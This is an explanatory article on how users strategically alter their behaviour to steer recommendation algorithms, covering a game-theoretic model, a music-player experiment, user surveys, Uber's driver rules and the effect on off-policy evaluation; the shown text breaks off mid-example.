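# Designing platform algorithms that give users no reason to game them

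## Users who respond to the algorithm as well as to the content

Many online services use a person's past behavior to choose what to show them. A video feed records what its viewers watch and skip, a ride-hailing app records which trips each driver takes or refuses, and a hiring tool records which of its suggested candidates an employer interviews. Researchers call these services data-driven platforms. On platforms that offer content, the software that selects it is called a recommendation algorithm, or recommender. Most users know roughly how this works, and some change their responses to influence what the algorithm does later. Researchers call this strategization.

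An Instagram viewer might skip a cat video she would enjoy because she expects that watching it would fill her feed with cat videos, and she likes many other things better. This example comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), and participants in that study described similar behavior. One held back likes from enjoyable songs because "I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos". If a platform records the viewer's skip as a dislike, its data about her taste will be wrong.

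In January 2020, a new California law designed to turn many gig workers into employees pushed Uber to loosen its control over drivers in the state. Uber announced in *Keeping you in the driver's seat* that drivers would see a trip's destination and estimated earnings before accepting it. It also stopped punishing them for turning trips down, as Chapman reported in *California Labor Law Pushes Uber to Change Fare Structure and App Features* (2020). An organiser of Los Angeles drivers told Hiltzik, in *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers to win their support* (2021), that the new details let drivers tell whether a three-hour wait at the airport would end in a three-minute ride or a 40-minute one.

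Drivers then refused many rides. By April 2021, a third of those in California were declining more than 80 percent of their requests, according to a figure Uber gave the San Francisco Chronicle, cited in Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Pickup times had risen by 56 percent. So Uber changed the rule again. According to its *Upcoming changes to the Driver app* (2021), from May 2021 drivers saw the fare, destination and distance only while they had accepted five of their last ten requests, and cancellations counted as refusals. Hector Castellanos told The Markup for *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021) that the details were then nearly useless because he had to accept most rides to keep seeing them.

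The refusal and pickup figures both come from Uber, which wanted its old arrangement back. The pandemic was disrupting the supply of drivers at the same time, and California drivers had become able to set their own fares, so the figures cannot show how much of the change the rule caused. Still, the direction of the rule's effect is hard to doubt, because drivers knew the rule and acted on it.

### The assumption that both cases break

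Behaviour is exogenous when it depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. An exogenous viewer who skips a video would have skipped it whichever algorithm had chosen it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry point out in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) that recommenders usually assume behaviour is exogenous, as do many other systems that learn from people. Their paper gives the fullest model of what happens when this assumption fails.

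The assumption that people respond to each item in the same way under any algorithm is convenient for platforms. It lets a platform treat a skip as the user's judgment of the video. It also means that each user has one fixed pattern of behaviour, which the platform can learn more accurately as it collects more data, and that logs from the current algorithm can be used to train and test later ones. Platforms still often take engagement as a sign of enjoyment, according to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of how closely simulated survey respondents match real ones.

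A platform that stops trusting its like button can look for a signal that users don't fake, such as how long they linger on a post. This helps only temporarily at best, because users who learn about the new signal can change their behavior to control it too. One participant in the 2024 study already clicked away quickly from unwanted items so as not to "linger too long".

### A game between one user and one platform

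Cen and colleagues model the relationship between a platform and a user as a repeated two-player game. The platform moves first by committing to a hypothesis class and an algorithm. The hypothesis class, $\hat{\mathcal Q}$, is a finite list of user models, each a guess at how likely a user is to respond in each way to each item. The algorithm, $p$, turns the platform's current belief about the user into a probability of showing each item. The belief at round $t$, written $\mu_t$, consists of one weight for each user model, and the weights add up to one. The algorithm also reflects the platform's goal, which may be revenue, watch time or its users' welfare.

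The user looks at both commitments and then chooses a strategy $q$, which gives the probability of each response to each item. After that the rounds run on by themselves:

1. The platform draws an item $Z_t$ from $p(\cdot\,;\mu_t)$.
2. The user responds with a behaviour $B_t$ drawn from $q(\cdot\,|\,Z_t)$.
3. The platform collects a payoff $V(Z_t,B_t)$ and the user collects $U(Z_t,B_t)$.
4. The platform updates its belief from $\mu_t$ to $\mu_{t+1}$.

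Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other then responds. The model covers quite different businesses. For Uber, $Z_t$ is a ride, and $B_t$ is whether the driver accepts it, rejects it, or accepts and then cancels. $V$ might be a share of the fare, while $U$ might be zero for a refused ride and otherwise depend on the pay and on whether the trip takes the driver closer to home. For a hiring tool, the user is the employer, the item is a set of scored candidates, and the behaviour is whom the employer interviews and hires.

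The update in step 4 follows Bayes' rule. Each user model's weight goes up or down according to how probable that model had made the response that the user actually gave:

$$\mu_{t+1}(\hat q_i)=\frac{\mu_t(\hat q_i)\,\hat q_i(B_t|Z_t)}{\sum_j \mu_t(\hat q_j)\,\hat q_j(B_t|Z_t)}$$

Suppose a video platform has only two user models. Under the "fan" model, a user watches a cat clip with probability 0.9, and under the "occasional" model, with probability 0.3. The two models agree about all other videos. The platform starts with a weight of 0.5 on each model, shows a cat clip, and the user watches it. The fan model's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), which is 0.75. A second watch raises it to 0.9. If the user had skipped the first clip, the weight would have fallen to 0.125. One skip changes the weight more than one watch does because a fan is so unlikely to skip a cat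 clip.

Every model must start with some positive weight, because Bayes' rule can never raise a weight of zero. Cen and colleagues chose Bayesian updating partly for convenience, since economists have already worked out where it leads. They expect their findings to carry over to other ways of fitting a model to data.

### Where the belief settles

If the user keeps to one strategy for long enough, the weight collects on the user model that comes closest to the observed behaviour. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and a model's distribution $Q$ over the same outcomes $x$,

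$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For each outcome, the formula takes the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's true probability. The result is zero when the model's probabilities exactly match the true ones, and very large when the model gives a tiny probability to something that happens often.

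Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. Each observation therefore adds a small term to the logarithm of the odds, and the average change in this logarithm per round is the difference between the two models' divergences from the truth.

Suppose the user watches 60 percent of the cat clips. That rate is 0.3 away from the rate each model predicts, but its divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.31 from the fan model and 0.19 from the occasional one, so the platform's belief settles on the occasional model. The divergences differ because a skip counts seven to one against the fan model, while a watch counts only three to one in its favour. If the user watches more than about 64 percent of the clips, the platform ends up certain that the user is a fan.

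Neither model is right about a user who watches 60 percent of cat clips. The platform is misspecified for this user, meaning that no model in its hypothesis class matches the user's real behaviour. Its belief still converges to near certainty on a wrong model, and the weights alone don't reveal the error. Any real platform is probably misspecified for some of its users, for instance when it sorts people into a few standard types and somebody fits none of them.

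The platform's belief determines which items the user sees, and those items determine what evidence it collects, so a user model might fit best on one feed and worse on another. To handle this, Cen and colleagues use a result from the economists Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii. The procedure removes any user model for which some single rival has lower divergence under every belief the platform could hold over the remaining models, and repeats until no more can be removed. If the platform's starting belief gives every model some weight, then with probability one its belief ends up entirely on the surviving models. In the cat example one model survives, because other videos carry no evidence either way. In general several may survive, and the theory then gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a single prediction.

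### Naive and strategic users

A naive user picks the response that is best at the moment and ignores its effect on later items. The naive strategy $q^{BR}$ (for "best response") chooses uniformly at random among the behaviours that maximise $U(Z,B)$ for the item $Z$ on the screen. Because this definition doesn't depend on the platform, a naive user's behaviour is exogenous: it is the same for every algorithm and every hypothesis class.

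A strategic user works out where the platform's belief would settle under each possible strategy and picks the strategy with the best long-run payoff. Written out, the user chooses

$$q^*\in\arg\max_q\;\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb E\big[\,U(Z,B)-\lambda\, d_{TV}\big(q(\cdot|Z),\,q^{BR}(\cdot|Z)\big)\big]$$

where the item $Z$ comes from $p(\cdot\,;\mu)$, the behaviour $B$ comes from $q$, and $\mu$ ranges over the beliefs on which the platform might settle, given $q$. The minimum is there because several resting places may be possible, and the user plans for the worst of them.

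The term with $\lambda$ is an effort penalty. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ measures how far the chosen strategy departs from naive behaviour. For a choice between watching and skipping, it is the absolute difference between the probabilities of watching under the chosen strategy and under naive behaviour. The penalty per unit of departure is $\lambda \geq 0$. It covers only effort, because $U$ already accounts for the enjoyment a user gives up by skipping a good video.

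To illustrate the trade-off in the cat example, suppose the viewer gets 0.5 from watching a cat clip, 1 from watching anything else and 0 from skipping. The platform fills 80 percent of her feed with cat clips if it concludes that she is a fan, and 40 percent if it concludes that she is an occasional viewer. A naive viewer watches everything, because watching any clip gives her more than skipping it. The platform therefore concludes that she is a fan, and her average payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

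Now let her watch only 60 percent of the cat clips and all of the rest. The platform settles on "occasional", and she averages 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.72, before counting the effort. Her departure from naive behaviour is 0.4 on each cat clip, and cat clips make up 40 percent of the feed, so the penalty averages 0.16λ. Strategizing pays as long as λ is below 0.75. (She does slightly better still by watching just under 64 percent, which is as many as she can get away with.)

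The user in this game cares only about the eventual outcome, not how long it takes to reach. Models of far-sighted players more often add up future payoffs and discount the distant ones. With discounting, a platform could discourage strategization by waiting before it used new data, because the reward would then come too late to matter. In the game of Cen and colleagues, delay changes nothing. They think this is closer to how people reason about a feed, because users have a general idea that the platform will use what they do but little idea of when. That seems plausible for someone who opens the same app every day for years, but less so for an employer with one vacancy to fill. The 2024 study used a version with a fixed number of rounds, in which a user who expects only one round behaves naively.

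These definitions distinguish between Uber drivers' choices that look alike from outside. A driver who sees a three-minute trip on the screen and declines it, at no penalty, is behaving naively, even if he is calculating by temperament, because declining is the best response to that trip and has no later consequences. A driver who took a poor trip in the summer of 2021 because it would be his fifth acceptance in ten offers was strategizing. Drivers who took poor trips before 2020 for fear of punishment were presumably strategizing too.

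Cen and colleagues use an Uber driver's cancellations as an example of strategic behaviour. The driver cancels low-paying rides that he would normally accept, having learned that cancelling carries no penalty. The example does show that behaviour is not exogenous, since the same driver treats the same ride differently under a different rule. By their own definitions, however, the earlier acceptances look strategic, and the cancellations show what the driver thought of the rides all along. The example also fits their model loosely because Uber's rule is a fixed tally of the last ten requests and does not involve learning anyone's preferences.

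### Two neighbouring ideas

Computer scientists had studied people who react to algorithms before this game appeared, mostly under the name of strategic classification. In strategic classification, a decision-maker deploys a classifier, and a person changes the features it uses in order to get one favourable decision, such as a loan. Usually the person can move those features only a little from their true values. In the game of Cen and colleagues, the user has preferences of her own rather than true features to disguise, and she responds repeatedly rather than seeking a single decision. She wants the platform to keep sending her good items, which often means helping it learn her preferences. A later variant of strategic classification, by Sagi Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld, is closer to this game because its users may want the correct decision and not just a favourable one, but the interaction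 still happens only once.

Performative prediction, a term from Juan Perdomo and colleagues, covers any case in which deploying a predictive model shifts the data it is supposed to predict. Strategic classification is a special case, and Cen and colleagues present their own game as another, in which the data shift because users adapt. They also ask how useful data gathered in such a setting are when the platform wants to use them for another purpose.

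### How much the user has to know

The strongest assumption in the game is that the user knows the platform's algorithm and its hypothesis class completely before choosing how to behave. Cen and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong. They say the effects they describe would only get worse if users knew the platform imperfectly, but they do not prove this and leave it to later work.

Real platforms vary in how closely they fit this assumption. Uber's rule of five in ten came close, since the company published it, and the app showed drivers their running count and warned them when they were one request away from losing the trip details. Uber's later system for setting drivers' pay fits less well. When The Markup asked about it for *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), a spokesperson named some things that affect earnings but did not answer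 when asked whether the list was complete. Without a full explanation, drivers form their own theories. One, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, is that the app slows down offers to drivers who decline cheap rides. Uber disputes this.

A driver who holds that theory has a reason to accept low-fare rides whether or not it is true. A belief about the algorithm is therefore enough to make the exogeneity assumption fail, even without full knowledge. In the 2024 study, Cen and colleagues rewrote the model so that the user plans against the algorithm she believes she faces, which need not be the real one. The theory's exact results do require full knowledge. To work out that she can watch just under 64 percent of her cat clips and still pass for an occasional viewer, a viewer must know both user models and how the feed depends on them. Without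 that knowledge, she might skip far more clips than she needs to, or skip them when the platform ignores skips, and her data would mislead the platform without improving her feed.

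## Testing whether users strategize

Suppose a log shows that a viewer watched 60 percent of the cat clips in her feed and skipped the rest. She may enjoy only about that share of them, or she may enjoy them all and skip some so that the platform does not classify her as a fan. The log looks the same in both cases, and a longer log would only measure the 60 percent more precisely. A change to the algorithm would reveal the difference. If the platform limited cat clips to a tenth of everyone's feed, a viewer who enjoys only some of them would still watch 60 percent, while a viewer who had been skipping clips she enjoys would start to watch them all.

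A platform sees only a user's responses, not what she enjoys, and a response can reflect both her tastes and an attempt to steer the algorithm. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform whose new algorithm collects more likes than the old one. Users may like the new suggestions less but press the like button more often to push the algorithm towards something else, so the usual conclusion that they prefer the new suggestions could be wrong. No standard correction would fix this, because people differ both in their tastes and in their ideas of how the algorithm works.

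Comparing behaviour before and after a change of algorithm is of limited use, because other things can change at the same time. In Uber's case, the pandemic and the drivers' new control over fares made the comparison hard to interpret. A randomized trial of two algorithms avoids this problem, but the two groups still see different items in a different order. A viewer who skips her tenth cat clip in a row may be bored rather than trying to influence what she sees next. The game model leaves out boredom, since a user's payoff from an item depends only on that item and her response to it. So users who behave differently under two algorithms are not necessarily strategizing.

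### What a naive user ignores

Cen and colleagues got round this problem by leaving the algorithm alone and changing what people believed about it. Write $\pi(b\,|\,z;A,T)$ for the probability that a user gives response $b$ to item $z$ when she believes that the algorithm is $A$ and expects $T$ rounds. Neither $A$ nor $T$ matters to a naive user, so for any two beliefs $A$ and $A'$ and any two horizons $T$ and $T'$,

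$$\pi(b\,|\,z;A,T)=\pi(b\,|\,z;A',T')$$

A strategic user's behaviour can depend on what she thinks the app counts and on whether she expects further recommendations. She may want to watch a cat clip without being shown more like it. If she thinks the app counts likes but not viewing time, she can watch to the end without pressing like. If she thinks it counts viewing time, she may stop the clip early. If she expects no further recommendations, she has no reason to withhold the like or stop early.

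An experimenter can look for strategizing by checking whether users' behaviour changes with what they believe about the algorithm or with whether they expect later recommendations. Naive users should show neither change, provided that everybody receives items in the same way.

### The music-player experiment

To look for both signs, Cen and colleagues built their own music player. They recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online service that supplies study participants. They dropped 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed at least two attention checks and 15 whose figures lay more than four standard deviations from the average. That left 657. (Their regression tables list 660.)

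Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it. Whatever the listener did, the player drew songs at random, without repeats, from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres. Any systematic difference between groups therefore had to come from what the researchers had told them.

Each participant first read one of two descriptions of the study, assigned at random. One said the researchers wanted to learn what music the general population likes. The other said they were testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn the participant's tastes and recommend songs at the end. Only participants who read the second description had a reason to plan ahead.

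Everyone then did a warm-up session, with instructions to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the next session, the researchers gave each participant one of three messages, again at random:

- **No information:** carry on as you would on Spotify or Pandora.
- **Likes:** the algorithm will now pay more attention to your likes and dislikes.
- **Dwell time:** the algorithm will now pay more attention to how long you spend on each song.

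The two descriptions and three messages made six groups, a 3-by-2 design. Cen and colleagues had registered five outcomes in advance: the number of songs a person liked or disliked, skips within a song's first five seconds, other clicks on the player (such as pausing or jumping ahead), the average time spent on a song, and how much that time varied from song to song.

The table gives the average effect of each message or promise in the second session, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance, and an estimate more than about twice its standard error usually counts as statistically significant. The effects of the two messages are measured against the group without information, and the effect of the promise against everyone who did not expect recommendations.

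| Outcome | Likes message | Dwell-time message | Promise of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 (0.7) | −3.0 (0.7) | +3.6 (0.7) |
| Fast skips | no clear change | no clear change | +3.0 (0.97) |
| Other clicks | no clear change | no clear change | +6.9 (2.6) |
| Average dwell time (log) | no clear change | no clear change | −0.2 (0.1) |
| Variation in dwell time (log) | −0.2, not significant after correction | +0.2, not significant after correction | −0.3 (0.1) |

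People shown the likes message rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80 percent more than the 6.4 rated by people shown the dwell-time message, which was worded only slightly differently. Ratings fell in the dwell-time group even though its message never mentioned likes. Participants seem to have already assumed that music services track likes, and to have used the like button less when they learned that something else mattered more. In the dwell-time group, 23 percent rated at most one song, against 15 percent of the group without information and 4 percent of the likes group.

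The promise of recommendations, by contrast, hardly changed the share of people who rated one song or none, but it raised the share who rated more than 20 from 6 to 17 percent. People who expected recommendations also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues interpret this as an effort to train the algorithm, in which listeners go through many songs quickly and give up some of the pleasure of hearing the good ones to the end.

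The researchers had expected younger people to strategize more. They did not find this, but younger and older participants did differ in method. The promise added 5.6 fast skips among participants under 35 and 1.3 among older ones, while older participants added more likes and dislikes (4.4 against 2.7, a gap that could be chance). The promise added 4.7 ratings among people who used music services more than once a week and only 1.5 among less frequent users, which fits the idea that people strategize more when they have more to gain. But the sample included only about 200 infrequent users, and the researchers had planned slightly different comparisons. They had meant to single out people under 25, but had only 72 of them, and TikTok users, whom they could not identify because they mistakenly left out the question.

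### Were the participants pleasing the researchers?

People in experiments often do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. It is a concern here because telling users that likes now count more can sound like a request for likes.

Cen and colleagues reply that a demand effect does not easily explain the response to the promise of recommendations. Each participant saw only one description of the study, so she could not easily guess what the other group had read, and the description said nothing about how the algorithm worked. Their best argument is that clicks on the rest of the player also rose, although no message had mentioned them. They also point to the fall in likes in the dwell-time group. This is good evidence but not decisive, because a cooperative participant who hears that listening time now matters more may conclude that the researchers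 care less about the buttons. Finally, they argue that a demand effect would not differ by age, but older and younger people could have different ideas of how to be helpful.

### Where the experiment is weak

The dwell-time results are the least secure. A listener who wants to steer an algorithm that tracks dwell time should spend longer on songs she wants more of and less time on the others, which would make her times more varied without changing their average. The dwell-time group's times did become more varied, and the likes group's less so. But neither change was significant at the usual 5 percent level after Cen and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes, some of which will look significant by chance. They nonetheless cite the likes group's change as significant when they argue against demand effects.

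A deeper difficulty is that people reacted to the messages about as strongly whether or not they had been promised recommendations. In the theory, a strategic user cares what the algorithm tracks only if it will choose something for her later, so the messages should have affected only people who expected recommendations. The interaction between message and promise would then have been twice the message's average effect, or about −0.78 for the dwell-time message on the regression's logarithmic scale. Cen and colleagues estimated −0.05, with a standard error of 0.20.

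Cen and colleagues call this surprising. They suggest that participants share a belief, from using real music services, that likes are the best way to shape recommendations, and so press the button more whenever they have an incentive. That explains why the promise raised likes in every group, but not why the messages worked on people without an incentive. Those people may have acted out of habit, if people who steer Spotify every day keep doing so in a lab. They may also have wanted to help. A participant who knows that researchers want to learn about musical taste, and which signal they read, may express her taste through that signal without thinking about her own future feed.

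People who hurry through songs hear more of them and have more chances to press like. In an appendix, Cen and colleagues count likes and dislikes per song heard. By this measure, the effect of the promise is no larger than its standard error (0.17 for both), while the effects of the two messages remain clear. They say this does not alter their interpretation, but it suggests that the promise mainly made people sample faster. That is still a forward-looking change in behaviour, but it could also come from the words "music discovery" putting people in a mood to browse.

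The experiment also took place in a lab, where participants spent ten minutes with an unfamiliar player and learned from a message what people normally have to guess from experience. Music is a low-stakes case, and Cen and colleagues do not claim their results carry over to news or labour platforms.

The assumption of exogenous behaviour still fails. People responded differently to songs from the same random source because they believed different things about the algorithm. This is a problem for a platform that wants to reuse its logs, whether people did it to steer the algorithm, from habit or to be helpful. The experiment is less conclusive about their motive, and because it measures averages, it cannot show how many participants strategized.

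### How many people say they do it

After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they had changed how they interacted with songs from one session to another, and 53 percent said they probably or definitely had. The likes message raised this share by 23 percentage points and the dwell-time message raised it by 16. Participants who denied changing also gave more likes after the likes message and fewer after the dwell-time message, so they may have adapted without noticing. Self-reports can also overstate strategizing, because some participants who received neither a message nor a promise reported a change too, perhaps because they were getting used to the player.

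The researchers also asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them on the platforms they use in daily life. By their count, about 47 percent clearly do, 28 percent do not, and the rest gave unclear answers. One person had "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and punk in general. Others kept several YouTube accounts, or looked things up in a browser's private mode to avoid affecting their recommendations.

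The 47 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions and averaged the results, and the share of strategizers had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also suggested examples of strategizing to people who had just spent ten minutes in a study of it.

Other surveys have found similar rates. For *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in December 2022 and January 2023 to inform their game-theoretic model. About 60 percent said they do things to influence their future feed. Twenty-one percent said they make sure to watch the kind of video they want more of, and 17 percent said they deliberately give likes, follows and similar signals. A few said they watch videos they do not enjoy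 to avoid signaling that they dislike the whole category.

Much of this is mild. Someone who watches a video she likes, and is glad that the app will record it, may be doing just what a naive user would do. Haupt and colleagues came closer to a test when they asked whether people would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. Only 28 of the 100 described a change. Ten would watch things they now avoid being associated with, nine would watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, and nine would explore more. The first group's reason is more about privacy than steering, which leaves 18 whose present behaviour seems to be shaped by how the algorithm will respond. Another 14 said they would change nothing because their recommendations would get worse, so they were also thinking about the algorithm.

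The sample was mostly white and between 30 and 59 years old, which is older than TikTok's audience. The respondents' theories about the algorithm were rough. Most chose clips about beard-cutting or weight loss when asked what they would watch to get more sport, and more than half explained such choices by whether the content was traditionally for men or for women. A platform that takes these views at face value will mistake an interest in sport for an interest in beard-cutting or weight loss.

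Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report newer figures from a larger sample of 591 people in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Of these, 234 answered about TikTok and 392 about Netflix. The researchers also asked the same questions of each person's "digital twin", a large language model given that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They counted someone as strategizing with explicit feedback if she uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of something, and with implicit feedback if she scrolls past unwanted content faster than she otherwise would or changes how she treats other content.

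| Share who strategize | Humans | Digital twins | Correlation between a person and the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, explicit feedback | 53% | 78% | 0.56 |
| TikTok, implicit feedback | 51% | 96% | 0.21 |
| Netflix, explicit feedback | 54% | 99.5% | 0.08 |
| Netflix, implicit feedback | 31% | 94% | 0.17 |

Around half of the human answers again indicate strategizing, with a lower share for implicit feedback on Netflix. The twins overstate strategizing everywhere and, except for explicit feedback on TikTok, do little to predict which people strategize. Slightly more than half of the TikTok twins also answered that they never use TikTok, whereas most of their human counterparts use it weekly or monthly. A platform that surveyed simulated users instead of real ones would conclude that nearly all of its users game the system.

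*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), another small survey, reports that most of its 100 respondents act strategically to shape their own recommendations and that 32 had also tried to influence other people's.

### A dispute over how much it matters

By contrast, three Google researchers, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They expect more of it from content creators and sellers. They think users who do act strategically will mostly be trying to help a favourite artist or outlet, and will rarely think through the whole system. The paper sets out research problems and does not measure how much users strategize.

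Part of the disagreement is over what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues call behaviour strategic when it anticipates the reactions of other agents. They describe a listener who selects a track she doesn't want because she expects it to bring her others by the same artist. They regard this as planning if she thinks the algorithm is stable or on her side, and as strategic if she believes the platform is pushing its own choice of content and acts to prevent it. Under Cen and colleagues' definition, she strategizes in both cases. Their definition is more useful for deciding whether to trust a log, because in both cases the log makes her seem to like a track she doesn't want.

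The surveys also don't settle the disagreement over whether most responses are sincere. They measure how many people ever steer an algorithm, but the damage to a platform's data depends on how many responses are affected and by how much. If half of all users steer, the logs are nearly clean when they do it with one click in a hundred, but not when they do it with one in five. The music-player experiment found large shifts in sessions that began with a message about the algorithm, but people probably think about the algorithm less in ordinary use. Boutilier and colleagues could therefore be right that most responses are sincere, even though about half of users say they sometimes steer.

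Cen and colleagues named field experiments as the next step. The nearest evidence from the field comes from hiring. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) posted two advertisements for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork, identical except that one said an AI would assess the applications and the other said a person would. Among 278 applicants, those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical (4.41 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale). The difference barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. But it held up in their controlled experiments, where people believed that an AI values analytical traits more than a human assessor does.

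Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played the recruitment games of a company called Equalture, which had not said who or what was assessing them. The more strongly applicants suspected an algorithm, the more they reported adjusting their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12. An applicant faces a single decision and isn't training a feed, so this setting is closer to strategic classification than to the repeated game. Still, the survey shows that beliefs about an algorithm can change behaviour when a real job is at stake.

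### A test that a platform could run

A platform has the users and the real stakes that the lab lacked, and it can copy most of the music-player design. It should randomize two things by account for the whole trial. The first is whether users expect their behaviour to matter. Half could read that their behaviour over the next two weeks will shape their later recommendations, and half that the platform will use it only for general statistics. The second is which signal users think counts. Within each half, a third could read that likes will carry the most weight, a third that viewing time will, and a third could get a notice of similar length about something unrelated.

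The notices have to be true. In the lab, the music player described an algorithm that had no influence on the songs in the sessions, but a company that did the same with its customers would be misleading them. The platform can avoid this by changing nothing during the two weeks and then doing what each notice promised.

That means freezing both the algorithm and each user's profile until the trial is over. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) describes a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75 percent. Luo's explanation is that the campaign exposed viewers to content with strong hidden demand, and the recommender learned this from their responses and kept serving such content for weeks after the campaign. If a platform sent notices about likes while its recommender kept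 learning, it could set off a similar loop, and would then be unable to tell whether users had reacted to the notice or to a changed feed.

Even with freezing, a user who skips quickly reaches items that a slower user never sees. To correct for this, the platform can reserve an occasional slot, say one in twenty, for an item drawn at random from a common pool, and compare groups only on those slots. Users will get a few poor recommendations as a result.

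The platform should measure responses per item shown, since counts per session rise whenever people move faster. It should record several signals, including some that no notice mentions, and look at the spread of responses as well as the average, because users who hold back likes and users who give extra ones can cancel out in the average. It would also help to ask a random sample of users whether they enjoyed the item, with a promise to keep their answers from the recommender. If people who expect recommendations skip more of the items they say they enjoyed, they are strategizing in a way that corrupts the platform's data. If they only rate more items, and rate them honestly, they are helping the platform.

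The most informative quantity to estimate is an interaction that the lab study did not find. Let $E_1$ be the effect of the likes notice on users who expect their behaviour to count and $E_0$ its effect on users who do not. If users steer the algorithm, $E_1-E_0$ should be positive. With equal groups, this difference has twice the standard error of the notice's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many users. That requirement is a serious obstacle for a study of 657 people, but a platform with millions of users can meet it with little difficulty.

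A null result would need careful interpretation. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI. Most of those who could read the details chose not to, and they played like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who did read them rejected more unfair offers. So a notice that few users open may change average behavior little, even if it affects those who read it. The platform should still compare everyone who received a notice with everyone who did not, because people who choose to read notices may already differ from the rest. Old habits can also hide an effect, because users who have steered their feeds for years may not stop after one message.

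False positives are more likely and have several sources. A notice about likes reminds people that the button exists, which could lead even naive users to use it more. The platform can test for this by adding a group whose notice mentions the button but not the algorithm. The interaction also helps, because a reminder alone should have about the same effect whether or not users expect their behaviour to count. Any notice may also briefly change behaviour, which the unrelated notice and a trial of several weeks should reveal. With this many groups and signals, a few differences will appear by chance unless the platform picks its main outcomes beforehand and corrects for multiple comparisons among the rest.

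Privacy is the hardest motive to separate from steering. A user who reads that the platform will not use her behaviour for her recommendations may start watching videos she was embarrassed to have on record, as ten of the TikTok users in the survey by Haupt and colleagues said they would in a private mode. She would be responding to the platform's record-keeping, and may not care what it recommends next. The platform can check which videos account for the change. Extra viewing of medical or sexual content suggests privacy, while extra viewing of cat clips suggests that people had been skipping them to avoid being recommended more.

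## Forecasting a new algorithm from logged behaviour

Before a platform launches a new algorithm, it usually tries to estimate from its logs how well that algorithm would do. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and they call the new algorithm the counterfactual algorithm. The platform can't simply average the logged responses, because its current algorithm chose which items each person saw.

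Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, measured how much that choice can matter. They used KuaiRand, a set of logs from a short-video service that sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. They compared the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos in both kinds of traffic. On average, people watched 34 percent of a video that the normal algorithm had chosen and 13 percent of one that came up at random. The normal algorithm tends to show a video to people who are likely to watch it, which probably explains most of the gap. (The data do not record a video's place in the list, which may matter too.)

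Reweighting is the standard way to correct for this. In the version that Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse, each logged response counts in proportion to how much more often the new algorithm would have shown that item. Write $p$ for the present algorithm, $p_{CF}$ for the counterfactual one and $N$ for the number of logged rounds. The forecast is then

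$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{p_{CF}(Z_t)}{p(Z_t)}\,V(Z_t,B_t)$$

If the new algorithm would show a film twice as often, each logged click on that film counts double.

For this to work, the platform must know the probabilities in $p$, and every item the new algorithm might show must have had some chance of appearing under the old one. The user's response must also depend only on the item and the circumstances in which she sees it. Douglas and colleagues find this assumption reasonable for a single recommendation slot on a home page, but warn that it may fail in feeds with several slots, or on social platforms where users affect one another. It fails even with a single slot and a single user if that user strategizes.

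### Twenty films and three user models

The error is easy to compute for the recommender that Cen and colleagues use to illustrate their game. Suppose the platform sorts 20 films into class A and class B, with ten in each. It has three user models, "likes A", "likes B" and "likes all". Each predicts a 0.8 probability that the user will click on a film from a class she likes, and zero for any other film.

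The platform earns 1 from every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film she likes, loses 1 by clicking on one she dislikes, and gets 0 from ignoring a film. Strategizing takes her no effort. One time in 20, the platform recommends a film at random. Otherwise it picks each film with probability proportional to her chance of clicking on it, given its current belief about her. Once it is certain that she likes A, it recommends each A film with probability 0.05/20 + 0.95/10 = 0.0975 and each B film with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

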